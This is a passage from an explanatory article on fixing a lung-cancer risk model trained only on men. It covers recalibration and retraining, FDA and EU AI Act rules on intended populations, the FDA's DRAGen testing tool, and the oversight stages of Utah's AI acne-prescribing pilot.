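In the version of the invented regression that gives never-smoking women a risk of 0.67%, recalibrating with α = 1.1 and β = 1 would raise that to the true 2%. It would also correct every other woman's risk, because smoking has the same effect in both sexes in this version. Real differences may be less uniform. Recalibration also does not change how women rank by risk, as long as β is positive. *Mortality prediction using SAPS II* found this limit in 77,490 admissions to French intensive-care units. Adjusting an old score improved its overall calibration but left the fit uneven and the AUROC unchanged. A version with six more inputs, including sex, had better overall calibration, a more even fit and a higher AUROC.

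Recalibrating the lung-cancer model on more men would not be enough. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) describes a model for predicting death in intensive care that researchers recalibrated on patients from its original source. In later tests on patients from that source, the calibration slope was between 0.90 and 0.98, where 1 is ideal. On patients from other American hospitals it was 0.72, which means the predictions were too extreme. The recalibration still roughly halved the model's Brier score (lower is better) in those hospitals, but the researchers conclude that each new setting needs its own recalibration.

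Adding women to the training data can also improve how the model ranks them. The Dutch intensive-care study is a close parallel. The Maasstad model, trained without heart-surgery patients, had an AUROC of 0.641 on those at OLVG. Adding OLVG's data to the training set raised this to 0.715, level with OLVG's own model, and did not change accuracy for Maasstad's patients. But the pooled model still predicted three times the actual risk for heart-surgery patients at the academic centre. Hospitals may therefore need both new data to improve the ranking and recalibration to correct the percentages. *Multicenter validation and updating of the ELDER-ICU model for severity assessment* (2026) reports similar results. Retraining raised the AUROC by 0.066 at a South Korean site and 0.076 at a Chinese one, while recalibration improved the predicted percentages across sites.

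With enough data, developers could train a separate model for women. In the studies described earlier, a mixed model did best for liver cancer, but separate models did best for aneurysms. A separate model can learn signs specific to women, but it can't use men's records to learn the signs that both sexes share. *Diagnosis-based mortality prediction for intensive care unit patients via transfer learning* (2025) tests a compromise, in which a model learns from a large group of patients and then adapts to a smaller one.

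| Repair | Data needed from women | What it can correct | What may remain wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | Enough cancers in each group of similar women | Nothing directly, but it locates the errors | Every error it finds |
| Recalibration | A few dozen cancers for a simple correction | Risks that are too high or too low overall | The ranking of women, and errors in particular groups |
| Adding women to training | More, if the signs differ between the sexes | The ranking and the percentages | Percentages at a new hospital |
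| Separate model | The most | Signs specific to women | Unstable predictions if few women had cancer |

For the men-only model, it is sensible to validate it on women first and recalibrate it if it ranks them well by risk. If it ranks them poorly, the developers should retrain it with women included, and consider a separate model only if the retrained one still ranks women poorly. The hospital can then change its eligibility check to admit women of the ages and smoking histories for which the repaired model has passed a test, and keep referring the rest.

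## What regulators require when a patient falls outside a model's intended population

An eligibility check needs a description of the patients a model is meant for, which the manufacturer should already have written. Regulators authorise a medical device for a stated purpose and group of patients, and judge the evidence against that statement. A company could therefore try to sell the lung-cancer model for use only in men.

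### Intended use and the label

A company applying to the FDA states its device's intended use (its general purpose) and its indications for use (the condition it addresses and the patients it is for). For the men-only model, the indications might be "estimating the six-year risk of lung cancer in men aged 40 to 80". Most devices reach the American market through the 510(k) route, in which the company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If the company later wanted to sell the model for use in women, it would generally need a new submission with evidence from women. The FDA can approve some changes in advance, such as periodic retraining, but these must keep the device within its intended use. European law also requires the instructions for a medical device to name its target patients.

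The FDA's 2014 guidance, *Evaluation of Sex-Specific Data in Medical Device Clinical Studies*, recommends but does not require that studies enrol men and women in proportions that reflect who has the disease, and that companies analyse the results by sex. Lung cancer is common in women, so an FDA reviewer would probably ask why an applicant had tested its model only on men.

The label could leave women out of the indications or warn that the model has not been tested on them. A contraindication would be stronger, because it would mean that the model should not be used in women. The FDA reserves contraindications for situations in which the risk of using a device clearly outweighs any possible benefit. Developers with data only on men cannot show this for women, so the accurate label for the men-only model is "not tested in women".

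Neither wording stops a doctor from using the model on a woman. American law lets doctors use a legally marketed device outside its indications (off-label use), although the company may not promote it for that purpose. Off-label use is often reasonable when a doctor chooses it knowingly. But if the software accepts a woman's record and shows a normal-looking percentage, her doctor may not realise that the use is off-label.

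Some prediction models need no FDA authorisation. American law excludes certain software that gives clinicians recommendations, provided they can review the basis for each recommendation themselves. A simple calculator that uses age and smoking history might qualify, but a program that analyses CT scans does not.

### The FDA's draft guidance on AI devices

In January 2025, the FDA published a draft of its most detailed guidance on AI devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. It covers what companies should submit before selling a device and how they should manage it afterwards.

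For fiscal 2026, the FDA put the final version of the draft guidance on its B-list, which meant finishing it only if resources allowed, according to MedTech Dive. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency moved it to its top priorities on 1 October 2026, for the next 12 months. The guidance was still a draft then, 21 months after publication. Even the final recommendations will be nonbinding, but companies have good reason to follow them because the FDA decides on their applications.

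In the draft, the FDA asks companies to show that their training and test data represent the intended patients in characteristics such as age, sex and race. It also asks for results by subgroup and for a label that describes the device's known limitations. An appendix contains an example model card, which is a short summary of what a model does, how developers tested it and where it may fail.

These recommendations would help the woman most if the company wanted to sell the model for use in both men and women, because reviewers would then see that the data included no women. If the company asked to sell it only for use in men, a dataset of men would represent the intended patients.

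Subgroup results can also mean little when the subgroup is small. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 people in a test set are women, each with a 2% risk of lung cancer. The expected number of cancers among them is 0.4, so the test would provide almost no information about how well the model predicts women's risk. Readers of the model card need to know how many women developed cancer as well as how many were tested.

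The draft also recommends how and when companies should describe their plans for monitoring a model after release, according to 24x7, a trade magazine for people who maintain medical equipment. A plan might track changes in the mix of patients or drops in the model's accuracy. For lung-cancer risk, a drop in accuracy could take years to show. A change in the mix of patients would show sooner, though not in time for the first women assessed.

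The draft relies on testing and disclosure before a device is used, and monitoring afterwards. It does not require the device to detect unfamiliar patients at the moment of use. A company could still include an OOD detector among its safety measures, and the FDA could then examine how well it works.

RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reports that device industry groups found the draft too focused on complex AI devices and wanted recommendations suited to simpler ones. The objection has some merit for a risk calculator with three inputs, where an eligibility check might help more than a long monitoring plan. The FDA is also considering separate rules for generative AI, and in August 2026 it published a discussion paper asking for comments on how to evaluate such devices before release and monitor them afterwards.

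### DRAGen

The FDA also develops tools for testing models when data are scarce. The FDA's *Identifying and Measuring Artificial Intelligence (AI) Bias for Enhancing Health Equity* describes the lack of basic methods for measuring performance in subgroups as a major gap in regulatory science. One of its tools is DRAGen (Decision Region Analysis for Generalizability), which examines how a model behaves on cases that are not in the test data. Developers can use it voluntarily before release. It works as follows:

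1. The tool picks three cases from the test data, such as three chest X-rays.
2. It blends them in many different proportions to create "virtual" cases.
3. The model classifies each virtual case, which produces a map of its answers in the area between the three real ones.
4. The tool repeats this with many other sets of three and adds up how much of the mapped area belongs to each answer.

If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the three real cases, each virtual case is

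x = a·x₁ + b·x₂ + c·x₃, where a + b + c = 1

Burgon, Petrick and colleagues, who developed DRAGen at the FDA, tested it in 2024 on networks that classified chest X-rays by the patient's sex, race, age group or covid-19 status. For each task, one answer took up a disproportionate share of the map, even though the networks did about equally well on both answers in ordinary tests. The networks also tended to give that answer too often for patients from groups missing from the training data, and in the covid-19 task that answer was "negative".

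If "no cancer" dominated the men-only model's map, the developers would have reason to fear that the model would miss cancers in unfamiliar patients, including women. They would learn the likely direction of the errors but not their size, and that direction might be wrong for women in particular.

DRAGen cannot create women's records by blending men's. In the invented regression, every man has the value 1 for sex, so every virtual patient also has the value a + b + c = 1. The tool would never test the model with the value 0 or show how the unknown coefficient w affects women. Similarly, if the three men have lung volumes of 5.5, 6.5 and 7.5 litres and the proportions are all positive, no blend can have a volume of 4.7 litres. The developers would learn more from even a modest number of real records from women.

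### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets binding duties for "high-risk" AI systems. This category includes AI medical devices that need approval from an independent body under EU device law, as most diagnostic software does. It would almost certainly include a lung-cancer model.

Article 10 requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose, and to have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system is meant to be used. Developers must also look for possible biases and gaps in the data. As with the FDA's draft, a company can reduce the mismatch between its data and the intended population either by adding data from women or by declaring that the model is only for men.

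The Act also places duties on the hospital. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses a high-risk system must follow the system's instructions. If it controls the input data, it must also ensure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. A hospital that routinely entered women's records into a model sold for men would arguably breach both duties. The Act does not specify how the hospital should prevent this, but an eligibility check would be an obvious way.

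Article 15 requires companies to state a system's accuracy in its instructions and to make the system as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from its surroundings. They may use backup or fail-safe plans to achieve this resilience. Of all these texts, the Act's preamble comes closest to describing OOD detection. It mentions mechanisms that safely interrupt a system when certain anomalies occur or when the system operates outside predetermined boundaries. The preamble helps courts interpret the Act but creates no duties of its own.

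The Act therefore does not expressly require a detector for unfamiliar patients, although a regulator could argue that a high-stakes system without one is not as resilient as possible. The Act also relies on human oversight. Under Article 14, the people who supervise a system must be able to notice anomalies and unexpected performance, and to disregard its output. Noticing a problem is difficult when the model's output for a woman looks just like its output for a man.

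These duties did not yet apply to medical devices in late 2026. The Act originally set a start date of 2 August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay of up to a year, to 2 August 2028, partly because the technical standards, which may turn a general word like "resilient" into specific tests, were not ready. A month later the Commission also proposed to stop applying the high-risk rules to medical devices directly and to bring in requirements through device law instead.

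### Utah's acne pilot

Utah allows an AI system to prescribe acne treatments, but only within a narrow scope. Nolla Health began a one-year pilot of the system on 5 October 2026. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone, and the AI chooses from a short list of drugs applied to the skin. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes certain state rules only for the services described in the company's proposal. All parties must approve any change to the proposal in writing. The company may not use its terms of service to escape liability for harm.

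Utah's acne-prescribing AI must turn some patients away and pass others to a human. Leib (2026) reports in *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’* that the app is open only to Utah residents aged 18 or over. Sunil (2026) reports in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* that people with severe or complex acne are referred to a doctor. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* adds that the company's clinicians take over when a patient does not improve or needs a drug that is not topical. According to *Utah Clears World's First Autonomous (Acne) Prescriptions without Doctors* (2026), a news summary reposted on a web forum, the AI must also hand over a case if it cannot "confidently select a treatment".

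| Patient | What happens | What the rule depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Under 18 | Cannot take part | Age, after an identity check |
| Severe or complex acne | Referred to a doctor | Probably the AI's own severity score, at least in part |
| Needs a drug that is not topical | Clinician takes over | The type of drug |
| Does not improve | Clinician takes over | Weekly check-ins |
| AI unsure which treatment to choose | Clinician takes over | The AI's confidence |

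The age limit is an ordinary eligibility check that does not depend on the AI. The severity rule is less reliable because the app calculates the severity score from the photographs. If a patient's skin looks unlike the skin in the training images, the AI might score severe acne as mild, and the app would keep a case it should have referred. The confidence rule fails if the AI assigns high confidence to its prediction for an unfamiliar patient.

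Physician review is a second safeguard, but Leib describes it loosening over three stages as the pilot grows. Two physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the next stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the AI prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. After that, a physician reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation. To move from one stage to the next, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

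Those targets could miss a problem that affects a small group. If five of the first 100 patients had an unfamiliar skin type and the AI chose the wrong treatment for all five, agreement could still be 95%. Even if none of the 100 patients were seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could be up to about 3%. In the last stage, if five such patients received prescriptions in a month, the 10% sample would have a 59% chance of including none of them. The state could reduce this risk by asking for agreement rates by skin type, age and sex.

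Acne is a sensible place to try this, since most mistakes with topical drugs are reversible and patients can see whether their skin improves. Patients can't see that a lung-cancer risk estimate is too low, and the harm often can't be reversed, so the same schedule would be much riskier for the men-only model. After 500 patients with a six-year risk of 2%, the hospital would expect only about ten cancers, most of them years away.

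Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes broader rules that Utah's AI office published in draft on 24 November for the 2027 legislative session. The draft distinguishes systems that advise a clinician from systems that act before a clinician has reviewed the case. A review counts as meaningful only if a licensed provider evaluates the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches that patient. The lung-cancer model would be an advisory system, so a clinician would have to make the decision about a woman's scan. To judge whether the model's percentage should influence that decision, the clinician would still need to know that the developers had tested the model only on men.
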